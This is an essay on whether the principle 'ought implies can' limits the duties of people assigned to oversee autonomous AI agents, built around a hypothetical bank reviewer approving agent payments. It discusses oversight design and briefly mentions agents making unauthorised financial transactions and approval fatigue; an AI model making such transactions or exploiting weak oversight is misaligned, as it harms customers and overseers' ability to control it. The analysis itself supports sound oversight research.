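# "Ought implies can" and the limits of duties to oversee autonomous AI

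## What are prospective duties, and what does "ought implies can" say about them?

"Ought implies can" is the principle that a person is obliged to do something only if they are able to do it. Philosophers associate it with Immanuel Kant, but people also rely on it in everyday judgments. For example, people don't think a lifeguard ought to have rescued two swimmers a kilometre apart at the same moment.

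The principle has a new application in the supervision of artificial intelligence. Companies and lawmakers increasingly rely on a person to watch an AI system and stop it when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee a "high-risk" system effectively while it is in use, from December 2027 for some systems and from August 2028 for others. But a duty to oversee does little good if the person who holds it cannot carry it out. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that hardly anyone asks whether effective oversight of a given system is possible at all. If it is not, it is unclear what the person in charge of the system owes anyone.

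### Duty before the event, blame after it

The word "responsible" has two uses that are easy to confuse. A ship's captain is responsible for the ship's safety, and after a wreck, people may also hold the captain responsible for the loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, which gives this example, treats the captain's task as prospective responsibility and his answering for the wreck as retrospective responsibility.

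A prospective duty is a responsibility to make sure that something does or does not happen in the future. Retrospective responsibility is being answerable, blameworthy or liable for something that has already happened. People use the word "responsibility" for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that people often talk of someone's "moral responsibility" when they mean only that the person has a duty.

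Blame for a failure depends on a duty that was in force at the time. Anyone who blames the captain for the wreck must think he ought to have done something he did not do, such as slowing down in fog or posting a lookout. A passenger asleep below deck did not post a lookout either, but nobody blames the passenger, because keeping watch was never the passenger's job. Without a duty of his own, the captain would be no more to blame than the passenger.

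This is why disagreements about blame are often disagreements about duty. The Encyclopedia's example is voluntary euthanasia. Two people may agree on every fact about a doctor who ended a patient's life at the patient's request, and still disagree about whether to condemn her, because they disagree about what she was obliged to do. But whether a person had a duty does not depend on whether she deserves blame, since she can breach a duty and have a good excuse.

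One complication is that people sometimes have to pay for damage that was not their fault. Someone who hires a car may have to pay part of the repair bill after an accident they were not to blame for, because the contract puts that risk on them. Similarly, if John slips in Jane's shop and breaks a vase, most people think he should offer her something for it, even though he probably could not have avoided slipping except by staying out of the shop. The Encyclopedia suggests separating the duty to make amends from blameworthiness. That seems right, since John owes Jane money even though he did nothing wrong.

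So liability also rests on a prospective duty, but a different one. John had a duty to pay for the damage if it happened, and he can do that. The fact that he must pay does not show that he had a duty not to slip. Similarly, a company may have to compensate people who lost money because of an AI system, but this alone does not show that any particular employee had a duty to prevent the loss, still less that the employee is to blame for it.

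Whether someone is to blame depends heavily on what their original duty was. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not appropriate to hold someone fully responsible if the responsibilities they faced were unrealistic and over-demanding. One explanation is that the demands were real duties, but the person has an excuse for failing to meet them. A more radical explanation, based on "ought implies can", is that the impossible part of the demand was never a duty.

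### The principle and its source in Kant

Let O(A) mean that a person has a duty to do A, and let C(A) mean that the same person is able to do A. The principle and its contrapositive (the logically equivalent statement that runs from the denial of the conclusion to the denial of the premise) are then:

O(A) → C(A), or equivalently ¬C(A) → ¬O(A)

Under "ought implies can", a person who has a duty to do something is able to do it, so a person who is unable to do it has no duty to do it. The principle does not imply that people ought to do whatever they are able to do. A strong swimmer on the beach can swim out to the buoy, but it doesn't follow that she must.

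Kant relied on the principle in several works but gave no argument for it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he wrote that the action to which an "ought" applies "must indeed be possible under natural conditions". In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* he wrote that "duty commands nothing but what we can do". In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he cited a Latin maxim, *ultra posse nemo obligatur* (no one is obligated beyond what he can do). Stern (2004), in *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, reviewed the passages that scholars usually cite and found that there are rather few, and that Kant defends the principle in none of them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *freedom of the will and the highest good* likewise describes it as an intuitive principle of fairness for which Kant gives no argument.

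In his best-known use of "ought implies can", Kant infers an ability from a duty. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he imagines a ruler who orders a man to give false testimony and threatens to execute him if he refuses. The man may not dare to predict that he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could. Kant explains that the man judges that he can refuse because he is conscious that he ought to.

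Questions about oversight call for the opposite inference, from an inability to the absence of a duty. Stern thinks Kant did not use the principle this way. *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can*, a paper on how to read Kant, replies that he used it in both directions, and cites his remark that a duty to love is an absurdity because nobody can love at will. If "implies" means strict entailment, each inference is valid only if the other is. But in practice it matters a great deal whether one starts from the duty or from the inability. Kant's man discovers something about the strength of his own will, and perhaps reflection on duty can teach a person that. An employer who reasoned from "she ought to catch the errors" to "so she must be able to" would be making a claim about eyesight, attention and the length of a working day, and reflection on duty provides no evidence about those.

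The same paper illustrates the contrapositive with a small example. A woman selling her house has agreed to give the buyer a credit when the sale closes. She brings her chequebook, but the buyer insists on Venmo, a payment app that she has never used and cannot learn in time. On the paper's reading of Kant, she no longer has a duty to pay the credit there and then, but she still owes the money. The buyer can take the cheque or give her time to learn the app. When someone cannot do what was asked, it is worth identifying exactly which duty has lapsed and which others remain.

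Philosophers dispute whether the principle is true, and those who accept it disagree about how much "can" has to cover.

### Overseers, providers and deployers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions, with limited human direction. For example, a system that reads an invoice, looks up the supplier, schedules the payment and files the receipt is an agent in this sense, while a chatbot that only answers a question about the invoice is not.

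The provider of such a system is the organisation that develops and supplies it. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, and the overseer is the person assigned to monitor it and intervene in what it does. Provider and deployer are terms from the AI Act, and their legal definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* can overlap. For example, a bank that builds agents under its own name and for its own use is both provider and deployer.

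Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system, and in a position to do so and to intervene, in a way that substantially reduces the risks. That is a sensible standard for a regulator who wants to know whether oversight is taking place. It is less useful for asking whether an assignment is fair, because it excludes anyone who lacks the capacity to oversee, even if their contract gives them the role. The plainer definition lets us ask that question because it counts a person as an overseer even if they are unable to do the job.

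Discussions of oversight also distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches a system that acts by default and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They place the boundary between two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation. On one step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. On the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead. If the human is absent, the work therefore stops on the first step but continues on the second.

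Neither position guarantees real scrutiny. A compulsory sign-off is still a gate even if the person signs mechanically, and Baum and Laux state that someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, does not become an overseer in their sense. One person can also occupy both positions, which Baum and Laux regard as a hazard because a person whose approvals keep a process running may lack the critical distance to oversee it.

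### The bank reviewer

A hypothetical bank deploys 50 AI agents to pay invoices, issue refunds and move money between accounts. An employee, the reviewer, is in the loop because each proposed payment appears on her screen and goes out only if she approves it. Her manager has told her to stop every harmful payment, such as a transfer to a fraudster, a refund to the wrong customer, or payment of a supplier's invoice on which someone has changed the account number. The bank also expects her to monitor the agents as a whole and halt any that misbehave. The bank is the deployer, a software company is the provider, and the reviewer is the overseer.

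The case is invented, but its elements are plausible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation prompts before an agent takes a high-impact action. Mitchell and colleagues list unauthorised financial transactions among the things agents may do, and describe an "approval fatigue" in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a human reviews three hundred proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approves the freezing of customers' accounts. Slowing everything down would also have a drawback for the bank because, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), substantive review of every action defeats the autonomy for which people deploy agents.

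The reviewer's task is to let legitimate payments through and stop every harmful one. Either part is easy on its own. She can reject any payment, so she could stop every harmful one by rejecting them all, but then suppliers and customers would go unpaid, which is not why the bank gave her the job. If proposals arrive faster than she can examine them, and some harmful ones look just like the rest, she cannot do both parts of her task.

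She cannot stop every harmful payment while letting the legitimate ones through, so by the contrapositive of "ought implies can", she has no duty to do so. If a harmful payment gets past her despite her best efforts, she has not breached a duty to stop it, and nobody can blame her on that ground. This is fair to her but hard on the customer who lost their savings, because the bank's only safeguard was a duty that did not exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein holds that law has to be fair to victims as well as to culprits, and the customer could say something similar about morality.

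Now suppose instead that the duty stands. On paper, somebody is then guarding the customer's money. But the reviewer will eventually breach her duty, however hard she tries. If she is blamed, she becomes what Madeleine Elish called a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The customer has gained very little, since a duty that the reviewer cannot fulfil does not stop any payments.

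So either there is no duty and nobody guards against the harm, or there is a duty and it is unfair. Changing any one of five things might offer a way out of this dilemma: the principle itself, the wording of the duty, who holds it, what that person can do, or the bank's decision to run the agents.

- Reject the principle, and accept that the reviewer can have a duty that she is unable to fulfil.
- Weaken the duty, so that she owes the bank and its customers proper care and not a perfect record.
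- Move the duty to others, such as her managers, the bank as a whole or the software company.
- Create the ability, by changing her tools, her workload or the agents until she can do what the duty demands.
- Do not deploy the agents while nobody is able to oversee them.

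## Can people have duties they are unable to fulfil?

The most direct way to resolve the reviewer's dilemma is to reject "ought implies can" and accept that people can have duties they are unable to fulfil. A few philosophers think there are such duties, and some experiments suggest that ordinary people think so too. But such a duty would be of little use to the bank's customers if it neither guided the reviewer's actions nor justified blaming her.

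### Two arguments for the principle

Most philosophers accept the principle, but they have given surprisingly few arguments for it. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, discusses two.

R. M. Hare's argument for "ought implies can" starts from deliberation. Hare imagined a gale driving him onto the French shore. He cannot control whether he lands, so he can try to predict whether he will, but he cannot deliberate about whether to. Hare concluded that he cannot sensibly ask whether he ought to land either. "Ought implies can" would explain why, since the answer could then never be yes and there would be no point in asking.

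The argument works best when "ought" is part of a decision. Bradley changes the story so that the crew had planned to land in France but can't remember the plan in the chaos of the storm. They may still wonder "Ought we to land in France?", even though they will land there whatever they do. People can also deliberate about actions they can't perform. A driver who doesn't know that a bridge has collapsed can deliberate about whether to cross it. Cohen, in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, accepts that someone with a justified but false belief in her ability can have a "subjective" duty that she cannot fulfil. He therefore applies the principle only to "objective" duties, which depend on the facts whether or not the person knows them.

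David Copp's argument starts from excuses. Aurelia sees a man drowning, but sharks would attack her before she reached him. Copp concludes that morality doesn't require her to save him, because she can't. But people normally offer excuses for breaching a duty, so Aurelia may have had a duty to save the man and a perfect excuse for not doing so. Copp's example supports "ought implies can" only if it is better to say that she had no duty.

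Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, suspect that philosophers reach this conclusion by confusing duty with blame. Let B(A) mean that a person would be to blame for not doing A. With O(A) for a duty and C(A) for an ability, the argument they have in mind is:

O(A) → B(A)

B(A) → C(A)

Therefore O(A) → C(A)

The argument is valid, but both premises are doubtful. The first fails whenever someone breaches a duty but has a good excuse. The second may fail when a person's inability was their own fault.

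### The late paper and the incompetent teacher

Peter Vranas, who defends the principle, gives an example of culpable inability, an inability that a person is to blame for having brought on themselves. A student tells his professor at 8:57 that he hasn't started the paper he promised to hand in by 9:00, because he went to the cinema the night before. When the professor tells him to hand it in anyway, he replies that he cannot, and therefore has no duty to. If culpable inability cancelled a duty, people could escape any duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it.

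A defender of the principle can reply that the student had a duty the night before, when he could still write the paper. He breached that duty by going to the cinema, and he is to blame for the missing paper even if, at 8:57, he no longer has a duty to produce it in three minutes. Andrew Bassford prefers to revise the principle to "ought implies can or could have", so that the student still has the duty because he could have written the paper. The first reply seems sufficient, since it explains everything the professor can fairly hold against the student. Under either reply, the reviewer has no duty to do her whole task, because she was never able to do it.

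Richard Feldman's "role-oughts" are closer to her situation. According to Feldman, some oughts come from occupying a role. Teachers ought to explain things clearly and parents ought to take care of their children, even if they are incapable of it. If Feldman is right, an incompetent teacher ought to do something he can't do, whether or not his incompetence is his fault.

In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) suggest distinguishing the duties that a role normally involves from those in force at a particular moment. Suppose a playground safety worker sees broken glass where children play barefoot, but sudden paralysis stops him from removing it. Removing glass is still part of his job, but it doesn't follow that, while paralysed, he has a duty to remove this glass. The example goes back to Michael Stocker, whom Henne and colleagues count among the few philosophers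 who reject "ought implies can".

Another of them, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, argued in 1984 that "ought" only conversationally implies "can". Listeners infer a conversational implication from the fact that a speaker bothered to say something, and the speaker can cancel it. If a guest says "I ate some of the cakes", people will assume that he left some, but he can add "in fact, I ate them all" without contradicting himself. Similarly, telling people that they ought to do something is usually pointless unless they can do it, so listeners assume that they can. But a speaker can cancel that implication too, by saying "You ought to be at the meeting, though I know you can't get there now". On this view, the reviewer's inability makes it odd for her manager to urge her to stop every harmful payment, but it does not show that she has no duty to stop them.

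According to Bradley, Alex King distinguishes "natural" oughts, which people have just by being human, from those they acquire voluntarily, for example by making a promise. She holds that only natural oughts imply ability. This conflicts with Sinnott-Armstrong's view, because King makes ability a strict requirement for natural oughts, which no speaker can cancel.

King's distinction matters here because the reviewer acquired her duty by accepting a job. Bradley objects that Aurelia, a passer-by, could truly say "I ought to save him, but can't get past the sharks", which would be a natural ought without ability. He also cites the student with the late paper, but that example seems to favour King, since the student took on the duty voluntarily and Bradley agrees that it seems to survive. King claims only that voluntary duties can outlast the ability to fulfil them, so a further argument is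 needed to show that the reviewer's duty does.

### What ordinary people say

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people would say about such cases. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, tested this in eight experiments with Americans recruited online, with about 40 people per version of each story. In the first experiment, 80 people read that Walter had promised to pick up Brown from the airport but was unable to, because of either a car accident or clinical depression. They then chose one of four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able".

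In the car accident version, 80% of participants chose the statement that Walter was obligated to pick up Brown but physically unable to do so. In the depression version, 88% chose the equivalent statement, but only 32% agreed that depression made Walter "literally unable" to go, so the accident version is the clearer test.

Participants answered in much the same way when Buckwalter and Turri changed the story so that a man had been paralysed since birth, or so that no human could have swum fast enough to save a drowning girl. In the second version, 95% of participants still said that the man ought to save her but was not able to.

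People judged blame differently from obligation. In Buckwalter and Turri's eighth experiment, 79 people read about Walter's car accident. Of those asked about obligation, 85% said that he was obligated but unable, while 97% of those asked about blame said that he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that common sense rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can". They suggested that philosophers who wanted to excuse people for blameless failures went too far and denied that there had been a duty.

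Kurthy and colleagues thought the wording of the answers had produced these results. "Obligated, but not able" is a good summary of a story in which a man makes a promise and then has an accident, so people might choose it without believing that the obligation outlasted the accident. They gave 123 people the Walter story with different sets of answers. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". When the choice was between "obligated, even if" he is unable and "not obligated, because" he is unable, only 5% chose the first and 88% chose the second. Reversing the original wording to "not able, but obligated" reduced the share who chose it from 88% to 47.5%.

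Another 43 people were then asked what they had meant by their answers. Of the 31 who had chosen "obligated, but not able" and agreed that Walter was literally unable to go, 23 said they did not mean that he was still obligated after the accident. One explained that Walter "WAS obligated", in the past tense.

In four further studies, Kurthy and colleagues used clearer instructions and asked whether the person was *still* obligated under the circumstances. The results were almost the reverse of the earlier ones:

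| Story | "Has the duty, but is unable" (Buckwalter and Turri) | "Has no duty", under the new wording (Kurthy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Walter promises a lift, then has a car accident | 80% | 99% |
| A playground worker is paralysed near broken glass | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 86% |
| A lifeguard can reach only one of two swimmers | 93% | 79% |
| A bystander is paralysed while a girl drowns | 88% | 73% |

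Kurthy and colleagues tested whether the words "because he is unable to do so" pushed people towards the answer that fits the principle. Using the playground story, they left out this reason for half the participants, and 84% still said that the worker had no obligation, compared with 88% when it was included. So their results seem the better guide to what people think about someone whose inability is not their fault.

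The minority who disagreed often had something else in mind. Several said the lifeguard should at least try to save both swimmers, which she can do. Some thought the bystander's paralysis was only fear. Others said of the playground worker, "That's his job", which may reject the principle or just describe what the job normally involves.

### When the inability is the person's own fault

In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016), Chituc, Henne, Sinnott-Armstrong and Felipe De Brigard compared cases where someone is to blame for being unable to act with cases where they are not. In the first of three experiments, Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version he sets off on time but his car breaks down. In the other he decides that he doesn't want to go, and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated,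 from −50 to 50, whether at 11:45 it was still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. When the car broke down, 68% denied it. When Adams had stayed at home, 60% agreed, even though he could no longer get there in time. One participant wrote that Adams "won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to".

The researchers concluded that blame, not ability, drives these judgments. In their second experiment, with 195 participants, ratings of whether Adams ought to keep his promise rose and fell with ratings of blame, but not with ratings of whether he could keep it. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that people can have duties they are unable to fulfil. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016), he said many people find such duties unfair, "but I think that's the way morality is".

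Cohen is not persuaded, mainly because of a follow-up by Michael Hannon. Hannon repeated the story in which Adams stays at home, and 70% of participants agreed that Adams ought to meet Brown. When he then asked participants to choose the statement that best described their view, 58% of those who had agreed chose the one saying that Adams ought to have met Brown because he should have left earlier. They were apparently thinking of a duty that Adams had while he could still fulfil it, as in the reply about the student's paper. The other 42% chose something else, so Hannon's result weakens the evidence against the principle but does not remove it.

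Cohen also suspects that a wish to blame Adams led people to look for something he ought to have done. He gives little weight to the second experiment, because the car broke down unexpectedly and anyone who blamed Adams had probably misunderstood the story. Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the third experiment, looking only at participants who agreed that the person was unable to act. Judgments about duty were correlated with judgments about blame (r = 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), but also with judgments about ability (r = 0.32), so it is too early to conclude that blame alone explains the judgments about duty.

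Philosophers disagree about how much these survey results should matter to them. Henne and colleagues compare "ought implies can" with the claim that all bachelors are male. Someone who knows that Pat is not male will not call Pat a bachelor, because being male is part of what the word means. If being able were part of what "ought" means, competent speakers would not say that Adams ought to do what they know he can't. Cohen replies, following Vranas and Michael Zimmerman, that a conceptual truth need not be obvious to everyone who uses the concept. This is a fair point, but it makes it hard to see what any survey could show.

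The surveys matter less if the principle is a claim about fairness, because people could be wrong about what it is fair to demand of one another, as they have been about other moral questions. The surveys can still test whether the principle is common sense, and it does seem to be, at least where nobody is at fault. They also suggest how people would react to a blameless overseer who fails. The two research teams disagree about whether the lifeguard who could reach only one swimmer had a duty to save both, but both found that people blamed her little on average. Buckwalter and Turri's participants gave an average blame rating of 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, and Kurthy and colleagues' participants gave 1.67, although a third of the latter group gave her at least some blame.

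### Bradley's three senses of "ought"

The two sides may be using the word "ought" differently. Turri later proposed that people use "ought" both to describe responsibilities and to encourage others to fulfil them (abstract in Bownds (2017), *how ought exceeds but implies can*). Ability limits the encouragement but not the description, because it isn't worthwhile to urge people to do what they can't.

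Bradley develops a similar idea in more detail. The truth of some sentences depends on the conversation. Michael Jordan, at 1.98 metres, counts as tall in a conversation about ordinary people but not in one about basketball players. Bradley thinks "ought" varies in a similar way and uses a standard theory from linguistics to explain how.

In this theory, every conversation treats certain possibilities as "live", meaning that the speakers take them into account, and ranks them from better to worse. "She ought to do A" is true if she does A in the best of the live possibilities. Let L be the set of live possibilities, best(L) the highest-ranked ones, and M the possibilities that she is able to bring about. "Ought implies can" then holds for her in a conversation if best(L) is contained in M:

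best(L) ⊆ M

Which possibilities are live depends partly on what the speakers are trying to do, and Bradley distinguishes three aims.

When people are deciding what someone ought to do, or advising them, they consider only what that person can do. Every live possibility (L) is then among the things the person can do (M), so the best live possibilities are too (best(L) ⊆ L ⊆ M). This deliberative "ought" therefore implies "can".

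When people use "ought" to describe an ideal, they ignore the limitations of the person they are talking about. The possibilities they consider then include some that she can't bring about, and the best one may be among these, so "ought" in this sense does not imply "can".

When people assign praise or blame, they consider what a person can do and what she could have done if not for her own fault. The "ought" used in blaming, which Bradley calls "hypological", implies "can" unless the person is to blame for the inability.

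The student's paper illustrates all three senses. At 8:57, "he ought to hand in his paper by 9:00" is true in the ideal sense. It would be useless as advice, because he can't write a paper in three minutes, but it is fair as criticism, because he went to the cinema. If he had been in a coma for the past month through no fault of his own, the ideal "ought" would still be true but the blaming one would be false.

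Bradley defends the exception for culpable inability, which may look ad hoc, with the principle that people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of what they do. The student could foresee that going to the cinema would leave him unable to write the paper, and that the paper would therefore not be written, so he is responsible for both.

Another objection is that, if Bradley is right, the student and the professor don't really disagree, because they are using the word in different senses. One of Bradley's replies is that they are arguing over which sense the conversation should use, which matters to someone who faces punishment.

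A more serious problem is that the ideal "ought" may not express a duty at all. People say that it ought not to rain on a wedding day, though nobody has a duty to prevent the rain. Bradley assumes, as most of the literature does, that "ought to" and "obligated to" mean the same. If that is right, "ought implies can" is false of some obligations, but if the two differ in meaning, the ideal "ought" is not a counterexample to a principle about duties. Either way, he and the principle's defenders can agree that it holds for the "ought" people use when deciding what to do.

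### The reviewer's three answers

Suppose 400 proposed payments reach the bank reviewer in an hour, which leaves her nine seconds for each. One is a transfer to a fraudster, but nothing on her screen distinguishes it from an ordinary payment. She works as carefully as the pace allows and approves it. Ought she to have stopped it while letting the legitimate payments through?

In the ideal sense, people can have duties they are unable to fulfil. The bank set up the review to catch such transfers, and in the best outcome she would have caught this one. Her manager can truthfully say so afterwards without implying she did anything wrong.

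In the deliberative sense of "ought", people cannot have duties they are unable to fulfil. If an overseer cannot pick out a fraudulent transfer, telling her to stop that one and approve the rest gives her no guidance. Better advice would be to look first at payments to new accounts, or to tell her manager that she cannot keep up. She could still click "reject" on the fraudulent payment, though, so whether she is able to fulfil the duty depends on what "can" means for an overseer.

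In the blaming sense, the answer is also no, because she did not cause the pace of work or the lack of information. Suppose instead that she had stayed up all night at a party and was dozing at her desk, and that the transfer carried a visible warning she would have noticed if she had slept. She would then be to blame for her inability, and it is fair to say that she ought to have stopped the payment.

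Even then, she is not to blame for everything she might have missed that morning. If another fraudulent transfer had gone through without any warning, she would have missed it even after a full night's sleep. Her tiredness would not explain that failure, so it would be unfair to blame her for that loss.

### Can a job description create an impossible duty?

The bank could reply that stopping every harmful payment is the reviewer's job, and that she accepted it. Feldman's role-oughts and King's voluntary duties both seem to support this. An incompetent teacher ought to explain things clearly, so perhaps an overwhelmed reviewer ought to stop every harmful payment.

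Explaining clearly is a reasonable standard for teachers because most of them can meet it, so a teacher's failure to meet it shows that he is bad at the job. But no reviewer could meet the bank's standard at that pace and with that information. If the bank replaced the reviewer with its best employee, the same transfer would go through, so her failure doesn't show that she is bad at her job.

One of Buckwalter and Turri's results seems to count against this distinction. Nearly everyone said that the man by the pond ought to save the girl, even when no human could have swum fast enough. But the study used the wording that Kurthy and colleagues later criticised, and they did not repeat that version of the story, so the result is weak evidence that people accept duties nobody could fulfil.

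The reviewer's consent does not settle the matter either. Walter promised something he could do at the time, before the accident, but she agreed to something that was impossible from the start, and she may not have known how many payments would reach her. If she had lied about her experience to get the job, she would be to blame for the lie, and perhaps for mistakes that a properly trained reviewer would have avoided, but not for missing a transfer that no training could have helped her detect.

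A job description can make examining the payments the reviewer's task rather than a colleague's. It can give her the authority to reject them, and oblige her to use the time she has well and to report what she can't handle. These are real duties, and the bank can blame her if she neglects them. The job description can also state an ideal, that no harmful payment should ever go out. But writing that ideal into her contract doesn't give her a way to achieve it, or make her blameworthy for falling short of it.

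Rejecting "ought implies can" therefore does little to resolve the dilemma, because the duty that remains is an ideal the reviewer cannot act on.

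## What must a person be able to do before a duty to oversee AI applies?

The bank could point out that even with nine seconds for each payment, the reviewer could have pressed "reject" on the fraudulent transfer. If being able to press the button is enough, she was able to stop the fraud, and "ought implies can" does not excuse her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Anthony Kenny that shows what is wrong with this argument. Whenever someone asks him to, Kenny can draw a card that is either red or black from a pack, but he can't draw a specific color on request. Similarly, the reviewer can always reject some payment, and with luck it will be the fraudulent one, but she cannot pick out the fraudulent one when nothing on her screen distinguishes it from the rest.

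In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) defines a person as able to do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. Drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck on the first attempt is possible, but nobody is able to do it in this sense, because people who try usually fail. By this definition, the reviewer is able to press the button, but not to stop the fraud while letting legitimate payments through.

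### Skill and opportunity

A trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and ball has everything she needs to serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a specific ability. If she is miles from a court and has no racquet, she still knows how to serve, so she has the general ability but not the opportunity to use it.

Suppose the reviewer is trained in fraud detection and would find most fraudulent transfers if she had ten minutes and the customer's payment history. She has the general ability to detect fraud, and her training certificate is evidence only of that ability. When she receives 400 payments an hour, she lacks the specific ability, like the tennis player without a racquet. A duty to stop a particular payment at 10:14 requires her to have the specific ability at that moment.

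Even her general ability may be narrower than the certificate suggests. Some players can serve well only on a good court with little wind. If the reviewer trained in a quiet room, looking at one example at a time, she may be able to spot fraud only under those conditions. The bank would have to test her at her own desk, at the usual pace, to find out whether she can do the job it gave her.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

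Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. These are conditions for oversight to reduce risk, but three of the four also limit the duty to provide it.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The amount a person needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its ranking and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. If the bank's software sent payments whether or not the reviewer rejected them, she would have no duty to stop them, though she might still have a duty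 to warn someone who could.

Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. An overseer needs to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Without this knowledge, she can't have a duty to pick out the harmful payment, but she may have a duty to hold a payment or ask for help when she notices she doesn't understand it. It is harder to say whether anyone can know enough about an AI agent's reasoning.

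Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry out her decision. She may lack it if she is having a seizure, is severely short of sleep, or has a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. She then has no duty to intervene at that moment, although she may be to blame if she caused her lack of self-control.

The last condition, fitting intentions, differs from the others because a person can lack it and still have a duty to oversee. An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks and gives proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He is a terrible overseer, but he still has a duty to oversee the system fairly. If bad intentions cancelled the duty, people could escape it by not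 caring.

Sterz and colleagues recognise this difference. They hold that someone is morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if she meets the first three conditions, and that an effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. But their test for responsibility makes it too easy to acquire a duty. An employee at the next desk might see the same screen, have the same password and be wide awake, yet reviewing the payments is not his job. Ability doesn't create a duty unless the bank also gives someone the task.

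A deployer can undermine these conditions without meaning to. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who must file a report each time they override a system may hold back if they think they can't explain the override well. The reviewer might then approve a payment that looks wrong to her because she can't explain exactly what is wrong with it. She still has a duty to reject it, since she can still press "reject", but the bank's reporting rule has given her a reason to neglect that duty.

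### Monitoring and intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions in a framework for organisations that set up human oversight. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be capable of acting, and a suitable action must be available and practical in the circumstances.

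The more detailed account of monitoring is useful because each failure has a different remedy. Suppose a supplier's account number changed yesterday. If the screen doesn't show the change, the reviewer needs better information. If the screen shows it in small grey type among forty other fields, she needs a better display. If she sees it but doesn't realise that it is a common sign of fraud, she needs training. She can't identify the fraud in any of these cases, and Sterz and colleagues would describe all three as a lack of epistemic access, but only the third involves her skill.

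The framework is a less reliable guide to duties to intervene. Gaube and colleagues include willingness in an overseer's capability to act. An unwilling overseer can still press the button, though including willingness makes sense for a manager who wants to predict whether anyone will. They also count the cost of an intervention as part of its feasibility. Halting all 50 agents might cost the bank a lot of money, which may be a good reason not to do it, but the reviewer can still do it. Sterz and colleagues are more careful because they distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options.

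Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct individual outputs in real time from those who study a system's behaviour over weeks and redesign it, and from those who enforce laws and contracts. The reviewer might be unable to stop a particular fraud but still able to tell the bank's engineers that she has seen three similar ones this month. Her duty to tell them doesn't depend on her ability to stop the fraud.

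### Can someone who catches one error in twenty catch errors?

Ability comes in degrees, though so far I have treated it as something people either have or lack. A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, and a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in his life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Romy Jaster holds, roughly, that people are able to do something if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. That explains why the golfer is able to sink the putt and the darts player isn't able to hit the bullseye.

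Suppose a reviewer rejects 5% of harmful payments. This figure alone doesn't show that she has any skill, since someone who rejected 5% of all payments at random would also reject 5% of the harmful ones on average. We also need to know what share of legitimate payments she rejects. If that share is also 5%, she cannot tell harmful payments from legitimate ones. If it is 0.1%, she can tell them apart to some extent, but she still misses 95% of the harmful ones.

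What she ought to do depends on which errors she catches. If one harmful payment in twenty is for a duplicate invoice, and she spots nearly all of those but no others, then she is able to catch duplicates and can have a duty to do so.

Or perhaps she has a 5% chance of catching any harmful payment, whatever its type. She is then unable to catch any particular one, because she would usually fail. But if 100 harmful payments reach her and her chances of catching them are independent, the probability that she catches at least one is:

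1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

So she is able to catch some harmful payments but not any particular one, just as Kenny can draw a card of one colour or the other but not of a colour someone names. She can therefore have a duty to look carefully, which she is able to do and which will prevent some losses, but not a duty to catch the payment that emptied a particular customer's account.

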